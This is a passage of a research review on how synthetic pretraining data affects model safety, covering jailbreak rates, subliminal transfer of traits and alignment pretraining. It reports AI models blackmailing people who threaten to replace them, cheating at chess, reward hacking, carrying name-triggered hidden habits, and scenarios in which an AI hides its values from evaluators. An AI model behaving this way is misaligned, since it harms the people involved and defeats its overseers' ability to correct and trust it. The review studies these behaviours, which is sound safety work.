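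Wang and colleagues suggest that Phi-3's "textbook-quality" data may have helped, since the model did better than Llama 3.2 after training on about a third as many tokens. They call this a preliminary association and point out that the two models also differ in architecture and post-training.

A substantial amount of generated textbook material in the corpus does not guarantee a safe assistant. Hugging Face used a much larger share of it for the first generation of SmolLM than for SmolLM2, yet the first generation gave harmful replies to 71.4% of direct requests, compared with 44.3% for SmolLM2. Hugging Face changed much else between the two, so this difference doesn't mean that the textbooks made SmolLM worse.

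Wang and colleagues found that several of the weakest models often gave irrelevant replies to complicated jailbreak prompts, which lowered their rate of harmful answers. A small model's low rate of harmful answers may therefore reflect confusion, much as a low bias score may reflect guessing.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives much lower rates for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version of phi-4 that reasons at length before answering. It scored 7.5% on 120 harmful requests and 2.1% on 96 jailbreak prompts. *MedRiskEval* (2025), a study of medical assistants built from Phi-3.5-mini, reports that Phi-3.5-mini itself refused harmful prompts at a high rate on one public set of jailbreaks. On a second set, most of the models tested refused only about 20% of prompts and complied with about half.

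None of these rates measures how much real harm a model could do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a grading model checks whether a reply meets a written criterion, not whether it would help someone cause harm. If omitting material from the training data did deprive a model of dangerous knowledge, the model could still comply with a request but give useless instructions, and most of these tests would count that reply as harmful.

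### Pretraining text or post-training?

The evidence about post-training is good because researchers can compare versions of a model that share the same pretraining. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a web-trained model, before and after Meta turned it into an assistant. The probability of a toxic response fell from 20.3% to 2.6% for harmless prompts and from 98.8% to 62.8% for toxic ones. Post-training can thus make a web-trained model much less toxic in ordinary use, but it is considerably less effective when the prompts are toxic.

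Post-training can also make a model less safe. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of MiniCPM-2B, a small Chinese model, one with an extra stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The version with the extra stage gave harmful replies to 45.7% of direct requests, compared with 18.6% for the version without it. That 27-point difference is about twice the gap between Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, so we can infer almost nothing about the pretraining text of two finished assistants from a gap as large as the one between Phi and Llama.

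There is much less evidence about the effect of synthetic pretraining text. Wang and colleagues tested only finished assistants, as did Manduru and Domeniconi. Reddy and colleagues started from a base model, phi-2, but had no web-trained version to compare it with. Other researchers have run controlled pretraining experiments, but they added or removed toxic text rather than having a model write the corpus. The closest test of synthetic text is still the one by Li and colleagues, who developed phi-1.5, compared it with two much larger models and graded the results themselves.

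GPT-3.5, which wrote phi-1's textbooks, had been post-trained to behave acceptably, and a model trained on its text may learn some of that behavior along with the facts. If phi-1.5 is more polite than a web-trained model, even a perfect comparison of base models would not show whether the cause is what phi-1.5's corpus leaves out or the trained habits of the model that wrote it. Generating one corpus with a base model and another with an assistant, using the same seeds, and then training a model on each would help separate the two causes.

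Microsoft could run a simpler test on models it has had since 2024, the 7-billion-parameter ones that Abdin and colleagues used to choose phi-4's data mixture. Each model would answer the 86 prompts before and after identical safety post-training, and outside graders would score the answers. If differences in toxicity largely disappeared after post-training, as differences in capability did, the choice of pretraining text would matter mainly to people who use the base model or remove the post-training.

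## Experiments on what a model inherits from its generator

When developers use a model to write training text, they choose the topics and write the prompts, but the generator writes almost every sentence and supplies the examples, names and opinions. For phi-1.5, Microsoft chose the topics and a model wrote about a million tokens on each. The student model learns to predict the sentences the generator wrote.

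Some of the traits a student model might inherit are visible in the generator's text. A generator that has learned a wrong date will repeat it in the textbooks it writes, and one that overuses the name Elias will produce a corpus full of characters with that name. An assistant model asked for a chapter on a sensitive subject may write an apologetic refusal instead, and a student trained on enough of these refusals will learn to produce them.

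Generated text can also have a political bias that no one asked for. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of 2,100 human-written news articles. The models post-trained as assistants showed a consistent political bias and differed significantly from base models. Trhlik and Stenetorp measured the bias partly with language models, which showed political bias of their own as judges. They did not train student models on the generated articles.

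Factual errors are the most obvious thing a student model could inherit, but they are hard to trace because a wrong answer may come from the generator or from the student's own guessing. Average scores don't help much with this, since in Niklaus and colleagues' experiments the generator that got more equations wrong produced the better students. A cleaner test would put known false statements into a generator and count how many its students repeat.

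### "LLM See, LLM Do"

In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each answer 52,000 everyday instructions. They then fine-tuned three students, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and Llama 2 13B, separately on each set of answers. They measured more than 26 characteristics, including bias, toxicity and length, none of which the instructions targeted.

The students' general performance changed little, but they changed a good deal in other ways. Llama 2 13B's disability bias score rose from 7.71% to 13.88% after it was trained on the smaller Llama's answers. Toxicity scores rose by at least 8% in five of the six pairings, and by 40% in the worst.

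But the students did not always become more like the generators, often called teachers. Some became less biased after training on a more biased teacher's answers. Llama 2 7B's answers more than doubled in length after training on Mixtral's, and Mixtral's did the same after training on Llama's. The two models can't each have been twice as wordy as the other, so imitation alone can't explain both increases. The rise in toxicity may not be inherited either, since earlier research had found that fine-tuning an assistant on harmless instructions can weaken its safety training.

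The results for preferences look more like inheritance. Shimabucoro and colleagues had the students judge pairs of answers. After training on Llama's text, Mixtral preferred answers from the Llama family 4.4 points more often and answers from its own family 3.5 points less often. Llama 2 7B changed in the opposite direction after training on Mixtral's text, by 3.3 and 2.3 points. These shifts are small, and a student's original preferences still mattered more than the new data. A student trained from scratch would have no original preferences, so the generator's might have more influence.

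### Bias in repeated training

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,600 examples. The model itself had written up to half of them, mostly under prompts designed to produce bias. The task was to name a person's profession from a biography. Accuracy rose for men's biographies and fell for women's, regardless of the type or amount of biased text.

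Of all the models tested, those trained on text generated from prompts with no gender cues showed the widest disparities when recommending candidates for hiring. So a developer can't keep bias out of a corpus just by using neutral prompts.

Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance With Synthetic Data*, warn of a broader "value drift". They argue that a model with little exposure to real human language and norms may develop values that diverge from society's, and that retraining models on their own output could entrench those values. They offer no experiments, but others have tested a narrow version of the idea.

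Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on 27,752 human-written biographies, about 2 million tokens. They had the model write new biographies, trained on those, and repeated the process for five rounds. In "seeded" runs, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In "few-shot" runs, the prompt contained three real biographies as examples. The gender gap below summarizes how differently the model performed on men's and women's biographies when choosing between two professions.

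| Round | Gap, seeded, training continued | Gap, seeded, training restarted | Gap, few-shot, training continued | MMLU, seeded, training continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14% |
| 1 | 15.84 | 17.51 | 16.36 | 41.97% |
| 2 | 15.37 | 17.40 | 18.82 | 39.54% |
| 3 | 15.90 | 14.15 | 15.64 | 35.54% |
| 4 | 20.37 | 18.34 | 13.93 | 33.82% |
| 5 | 19.38 | 17.92 | 13.45 | 32.08% |

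Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of collapse appear. The first round supports this, because the gap widened in every series while MMLU barely changed in the seeded ones. That round is also the most relevant to a corpus like phi-1.5's, which involved only one round of generation. Later rounds are harder to interpret. The gap swung by about 4 points between rounds in the restarted series, and in the few-shot series it nearly returned to its starting value as MMLU fell to the level of guessing. Training on human-written biographies had also widened the gap, from 10.32 to 13.18, before any training on synthetic text.

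Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found a political version of this in GPT-2, a small, old model. It became more skewed, especially to the right, with each round of training on its own versions of US political news. Holistic AI's summary of the work, also titled *Bias Amplification*, reports that none of three remedies stopped the drift, even when they controlled model collapse. One remedy was accumulating data across rounds, which had kept error bounded in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' analysis. Preventing collapse therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's political leanings stay the same.

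### Subliminal learning

A careful reader of the training text could in principle find everything described so far. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that some traits pass from teacher to student through text that has no visible connection to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give a teacher model a hidden instruction, such as to love cats and think about them all the time, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that is badly formatted or contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the hidden instruction, and ask it many times for its favorite animal.

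In Cloud and colleagues' best-known case, student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored owls, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Traits also passed from teacher to student through computer code and worked mathematics. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to behave badly, and students trained on those teachers' numbers behaved badly too, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

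The explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same parameters, $\theta_0$. Suppose that learning to love owls shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let $J$ describe how a model's outputs on number prompts respond to small changes around $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters shift by

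$$\Delta_S \approx \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx \eta\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The shift that slightly altered the teacher's numbers is the same one that made it favor owls, so a student that copies the numbers tends to pick up some of the preference.

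*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this argument covers a single training step, while real training takes many. The argument also assumes that the teacher's parameters were altered, but the owl-loving teacher was only given an instruction. The guarantee doesn't hold if the student starts from different parameters than the teacher did, because the same change in outputs may then correspond to quite different changes inside the student.

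Gisler and colleagues ran the experiment closest to training on rephrased web text. They made GPT-4.1 nano favor a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things, such as microscopes. One model judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, a keyword filter removed references to the animal, and a second judge checked samples of the rest. When the favored animal was the dolphin, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned on 10,000 paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and statistically uncertain for owls.

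The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults to dolphins, including the claim that they are "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. So a generator that stays close to its source can still pass on traits that aren't in the source, at least when the student is a copy of the generator.

The effect is real but depends on the prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as developers do in pretraining. Tang, Anand and Paulo later found it in a much smaller model with all the parameters trained, so it isn't only caused by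 LoRA.

### When the generator is an unrelated model

GPT-4o generated training text for phi-4, and Mixtral generated the Cosmopedia dataset for Cosmo-1B. Phi-4 and Cosmo-1B did not start as copies of their generators. If subliminal learning requires a model to start from the same weights as its generator, these two models could inherit only traits that are readable in their training text.

Several experiments found little or no transfer between different model families. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained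 students on the answers. In their most effective setup, a student from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters. A Nemotron student, from another family, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the teacher and student do not strictly need to start from the same parameters. They used small Pythia base models, some of which share their initial parameters or the order of their training data. They fine-tuned many students on number lists and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

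| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

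Unrelated models can pass on a preference through numbers, but usually a very weak one. Exceptions included a rise of 61 points between two models that shared neither property. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability.

Ordinary prose may transmit traits more readily than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues note that traces of the trait's meaning remained in that text despite filtering, so a careful enough search might have found them. A pretraining corpus covers far more subjects than a list of numbers and is too large for anyone to read in full.

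The condition for strong transfer does hold, however, if a developer uses its own previous model as the generator and the new model starts from the same parameters. A harmless-looking corpus could then carry over traits the developer had hoped to leave behind.

### Generators with harmful traits

Researchers have found that harmful traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a love of dolphins. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) gave models a general tendency to give harmful advice, then used them to teach students on harmless prompts. The students, which started from the same original models, inherited some of the tendency. Changing the prompts changed how much they inherited, but the teacher determined which kinds of task showed the tendency most strongly.

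Dubiński and colleagues found that more complicated behavior can also pass from teacher to student. A student trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task cheated in more than half of its games, up from about a tenth before. In another experiment, students partly acquired a habit that appeared only when the prompt contained a particular kind of name. Tests that never include the trigger would miss it. The researchers call these results an existence proof, and some of their methods differ from normal practice. For the chess task and the main test of the hidden habit, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which a corpus of finished text doesn't contain.

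### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Shimabucoro, Gisler, Tang, Li, Chen and their colleagues all fine-tuned pretrained models. Proskurina and colleagues came closest to a pretraining experiment by continuing to train a base model, but they used only about 2 million tokens per round, compared with the hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in phi-4's corpus. None of these teams trained a model from scratch on synthetic text and then looked for the generator's traits in it.

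Tang and colleagues studied how susceptibility develops by trying to pass preferences, through numbers, between copies of Pythia saved at different points in its pretraining. Early copies acquired little. Transfer between teachers and students saved at the same point stayed weak until it rose sharply fairly late in training. A model that has just begun pretraining may therefore be barely susceptible. This is less reassuring if the generated text comes late, as it did for phi-3, whose developers added synthetic text in the second of two phases.

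### Remedies

Using several generators may dilute the quirks of each, but it can't remove a habit they all share. Shimabucoro and colleagues tested the dilution by having five models answer the same prompts. Training on answers picked at random hardly changed a toxicity score (for the worst of several replies) in Llama 2 7B, from 71.7 to 70.5, and raised it in Mixtral from 65.2 to 72.6. Training on the least toxic answer to each prompt lowered the scores to 42.7 and 42.5. Picking the least toxic of several answers from a single model lowered them to 50.7 and 43.2, so most of the reduction came from selection.

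Selecting training text for one trait can also select for others. In one example, the original model continued an angry political rant with more abuse. After training on the least toxic answers, it wrote that it could not provide responses containing profanity or insults. Refusals contain almost no toxic language, so selecting for low toxicity also selects for refusals, whether or not the developer wants them.

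Thakur and Hausenloy propose filtering for values more broadly, which they call value reinforcement. Developers would agree on the values they want, collect a small set of texts that express them, generate more like them and discard any that deviate. This might work well against visible leanings, though they did not test it. It would not catch a preference hidden in faithful paraphrases. Li, Chen and colleagues tried three other remedies for social bias, each of which helped only in some settings: labeling text as possibly biased, masking words that refer to groups, and adding a term to the loss to bring generated text closer to real text.

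Grounding the generator in sources should reduce factual errors, because the facts come from those sources. Grounding constrains wording less, and wording was the only thing the teacher in Gisler and colleagues' experiment could choose. Rewording the generated text might remove a hidden trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing or shuffling the data destroys the signal, but Askin and colleagues cite studies in which traits passed through paraphrased datasets.

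Other methods look for the trait directly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a way to recover it from the training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies it from the changes in the student's parameters, without access to the data. If such methods work on large corpora, developers could check for traits that people reading the data would not notice.

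Developers can also examine the generator before using it. Askin and colleagues conclude that whether training on a teacher's output is safe depends on how the teacher behaves as well as on what the data contains, and they found that a well-behaved teacher could restore good behavior in a student. But testing a generator's behavior may not be enough. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with token probabilities, teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed the preference.

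The most thorough way to keep out another company's errors, refusals and politics is to train the generator only on the developer's own data, as in Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining. The student can still inherit biases from that data, and Proskurina and colleagues saw such biases grow when a model trained on biographies it had generated. The student may also start from the same parameters as the generator, which is when subliminal learning is strongest.

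## Experiments that change dispositions through pretraining text

If a model can pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it, a developer may also be able to teach traits on purpose by adding text that describes or demonstrates good conduct. Several teams have added such text, or removed or rewritten text they considered harmful, and compared the resulting models with models trained on the unchanged text. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on controlling dispositions, but most of the teams changed only a small part of a web corpus.

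### Learning how AIs behave by reading about them

Much of the writing about AI on the web describes AI going wrong, from novels about murderous computers to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Some researchers worry that a model told it is an AI assistant will act like the AIs described in its training text. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of a model's developers or the interests of people. phi-1.5's single mild completion about a self-aware AI was weak evidence that different training text could lead a model to predict different behavior from an AI.

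Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more selective text in midtraining. The first model had ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a keyword filter to remove pages that discuss AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and replaced them with other pages. The third had ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, and the fourth had ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both pretraining and midtraining.

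To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned option usually offers something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The model answers by picking a letter, and the team averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, with the options in both orders.

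The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of the same questions, those drawn from articles and podcasts. For each question, language models wrote an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the good choice, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents take the form of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

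### From 45% to 9%

Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on the questions from articles, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AIs. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40% and 6%.

The table gives the rates for the questions from articles. "At the end" means the team added the documents only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, and half of those tokens were synthetic.

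| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Web text without discussion of AI | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
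| Misbehaving AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

A model that picked letters at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% suggests it had little preference either way, not that it was inclined to misbehave. Some models also tend to pick whichever option comes first. Because the team showed each question in both orders, this tendency pulls a score toward 50%. It was strongest in the ordinary model, which may account for part of the difference between that model and the one trained on little text about AI.

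The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good ones help. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on the textbook questions. The timing mattered more than the number of documents. Adding them at the end of training raised the rate to 74%, and to 68% on the textbook questions, with less than a tenth as many documents.

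### What lasted through post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The ordinary model improved, while the model trained on good examples throughout got slightly worse. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 22, so the documents' effect weakened but was still large.

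After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining had a lower misalignment rate than the ordinary model (27% versus 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for post-training to target. But when the documents came at the end of pretraining, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

Pretraining probably had more influence on the final model in this experiment than it would after a large developer's post-training. The post-training here used safety examples that dealt mostly with harmful requests from users, and hardly at all with deception or power-seeking by an AI. It also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training rewards its successes. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size that had more extensive post-training and none of these documents,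 chose the misaligned action 17% of the time, or 8% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. That is about as good as the model trained on good examples. OLMo 2 also did much better on tests of general ability, and that ability may have helped it identify the good answer.

Developers and users often fine-tune a finished model further, which can undo its safety training. The team tested this by training its models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the models mostly kept the rates they had reached after post-training. In an earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, which the team posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, about 120 million tokens of similar fine-tuning had largely reversed the benefits of post-training in the ordinary model and the one trained on bad examples. The filtered model and the one trained on good examples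 had improved. For the later version, the team changed its corpora and used ten times as many synthetic tokens. The earlier result would have been a strong argument for pretraining, because it implied that a model returns to what it learned there, but the later result doesn't support this.

Pretraining on examples of well-behaved AIs also failed to protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and all of them became broadly misaligned. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained on the good examples and then fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship".

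### Capability costs and side effects

Across seven tests of general ability, the ordinary model averaged 49% after post-training. The model that got good examples at the end averaged 47%, and the one that got them throughout averaged 45%. The latter was furthest behind the ordinary model on easy school science (74% against 85%) and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense (55% against 66%). The model trained on bad examples throughout scored 54% on PIQA, so the lower score there probably had little to do with the good conduct in the examples. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance.

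The documents had little effect on the models' broader character. On a personality questionnaire, scores for traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness barely differed between models. Before post-training, the model trained on good examples scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the ordinary one, but post-training removed most of these differences.

### Were the lessons too close to the test?

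Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, commented on the LessWrong version that much of the effect might come from how closely the test questions resembled the synthetic documents. The team had also added two sets of fictional stories about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and these worked much less well. Roger said this would be surprising if the documents were teaching good character in general.

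The team replied that the stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the AI should behave, because most of the text was plot and scenery. But in the later version, Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may have worked better mainly because they were similar to the test.

The results on the textbook questions partly rebut this criticism, because the team wrote no documents about those questions and the improvement was just as large. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and on many of the same subjects. The questions are also easy for a strong model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The experiment is good evidence that about 1% of a corpus can change which answer a small model gives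 to a wide range of dilemmas about AI, but weak evidence about what a model would do with real tools and a long task.

Another commenter on LessWrong raised the more basic objection that the main danger comes from AIs capable enough to see that power would help them reach their goals, whatever they have read. If so, training on good examples might hide the early signs of misalignment without preventing it. A test on 6.9-billion-parameter models can't settle this, and Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for realistic tests of advanced misbehavior.

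### OpenAI tries the same documents

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but not safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

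On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. This order did not hold on tests less like the documents. Some of these were chat tests, including tests for deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use and for compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. On most of the chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same, and on all of them both did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. In tests where the models acted as agents, for example by writing code to meet impossible requirements, the three had similar average scores.

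There were exceptions in both directions. The copy trained on good examples did better in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone who threatens to replace it, while the copy trained on bad examples did better on difficult questions about human well-being. OpenAI suggests that reading either kind of example might make AI misconduct more prominent to a model, so that it learns good behavior faster in later training. That would fit Tice and colleagues' finding that early bad examples led to a better model after post-training.

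These are early results from one model, and the team notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few or may have come too late in training. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests that more capable models may also treat planted text differently from ordinary writing. This is still the best test so far of whether the original result extends beyond multiple-choice questions, and for these documents it mostly did not.

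### Anthropic's documents and stories

Anthropic has had more success with documents about Claude's principles and stories of admirable AIs, which it used in training after pretraining. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where they faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documents and stories together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described how a character sets boundaries or deals with self-criticism in ordinary difficult conversations.

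Kutasov and colleagues also prepared several versions of a small Claude model, with and without the documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage. This test was less demanding than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 fell back on what it learned in pretraining. Its safety training consisted mostly of chats, so when it had to act as an agent in a dramatic situation, it may have continued the story as its pretraining text suggested. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the explanation, since safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than AIs in general.

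It also bears on an objection that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made before Tice and colleagues published their results. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's behavior, because assistants such as Claude 4 mostly behave as post-training taught them to, not like the Terminator. That is a fair description of ordinary chats, but if Kutasov and colleagues are right, pretraining matters most in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

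Two other Anthropic projects used similar methods. In one, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The models then reward hacked more or less often depending on what the documents described, and the change often survived later training. In the other, Anthropic trained models between pretraining and fine-tuning on documents explaining the rules they would later learn to follow. The reasoning is that examples of good behavior alone don't determine which principle a model learns from them.

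Training for good conduct remains unreliable. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models directly on scenarios like the blackmail test, which reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. All these experiments involved training after pretraining, so they did not test whether the same lessons would generalize better if a model learned them during pretraining.

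### Rewriting unsafe web pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) changed how a corpus deals with harmful subjects in general, and changed much more of the corpus than Tice and colleagues, who added text about AI. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, Datology AI and the security company Gray Swan AI, used classifiers to score web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the corpus.

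A language model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 so that they explained why their content was sensitive or harmful. This produced about 100 billion tokens. One source page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynching was connected to racism. The part of the conversation that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the place, the date and the souvenirs, and describes the victims as hanging from trees, which isn't in the source. Rewriting for safety can evidently lose or change facts, as other rephrasing can.

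The team turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses and explains why. They turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a marker at random points in unsafe text so the model would learn to associate it with harmful content. When the finished model writes, a search procedure checks how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation and discards the half where it is most likely.

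To test whether the effect lasted through further training, they gave all the models the same post-training, including refusal training, and then fine-tuned them on grade-school math, which can weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
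| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| With rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Complete method, including the marker | 8.4% |

Before any post-training, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the model trained with the complete method completed 11%. Post-training then made all the models look about equally safe, so testing only the finished assistants, before the math training, would have missed the difference.

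Maini and colleagues explain this by saying that "alignment is *not* unlearning". In their view, post-training hides harmful behavior that a model learned in pretraining, and further training can bring it back. A model that learned from the start to treat a harmful subject with care has less of this hidden behavior. The marker results support this explanation. When the team introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, the rate after the math training was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the marker was in the pretraining text.

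The comparison can't show how much each ingredient contributes, because Maini and colleagues added them one after another. The refusals and moral lessons came from the most harmful pages, so they added new subjects as well as a new attitude. The tests also reward refusal, which the corpus had taught directly. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks. They are inconsistent about whether the model refuses more harmless requests, mentioning a modest effect in the introduction but finding none in the detailed results.

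### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Harvard added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to a filtered web corpus. They trained models with about a billion parameters, raising the proportion of 4chan text in steps from zero to 25% while keeping the amount of clean text constant.

Their reasoning concerns how a model represents concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other concept:

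$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

Here each $v$ is a direction of length 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for religion. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units along the direction for religion, which damages the model's ability to write about religion, a harmless subject. In a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, the team found that features that were rare in the training data were the most entangled, and that adding examples of them made them less entangled. A model trained on more toxic text should therefore represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress.

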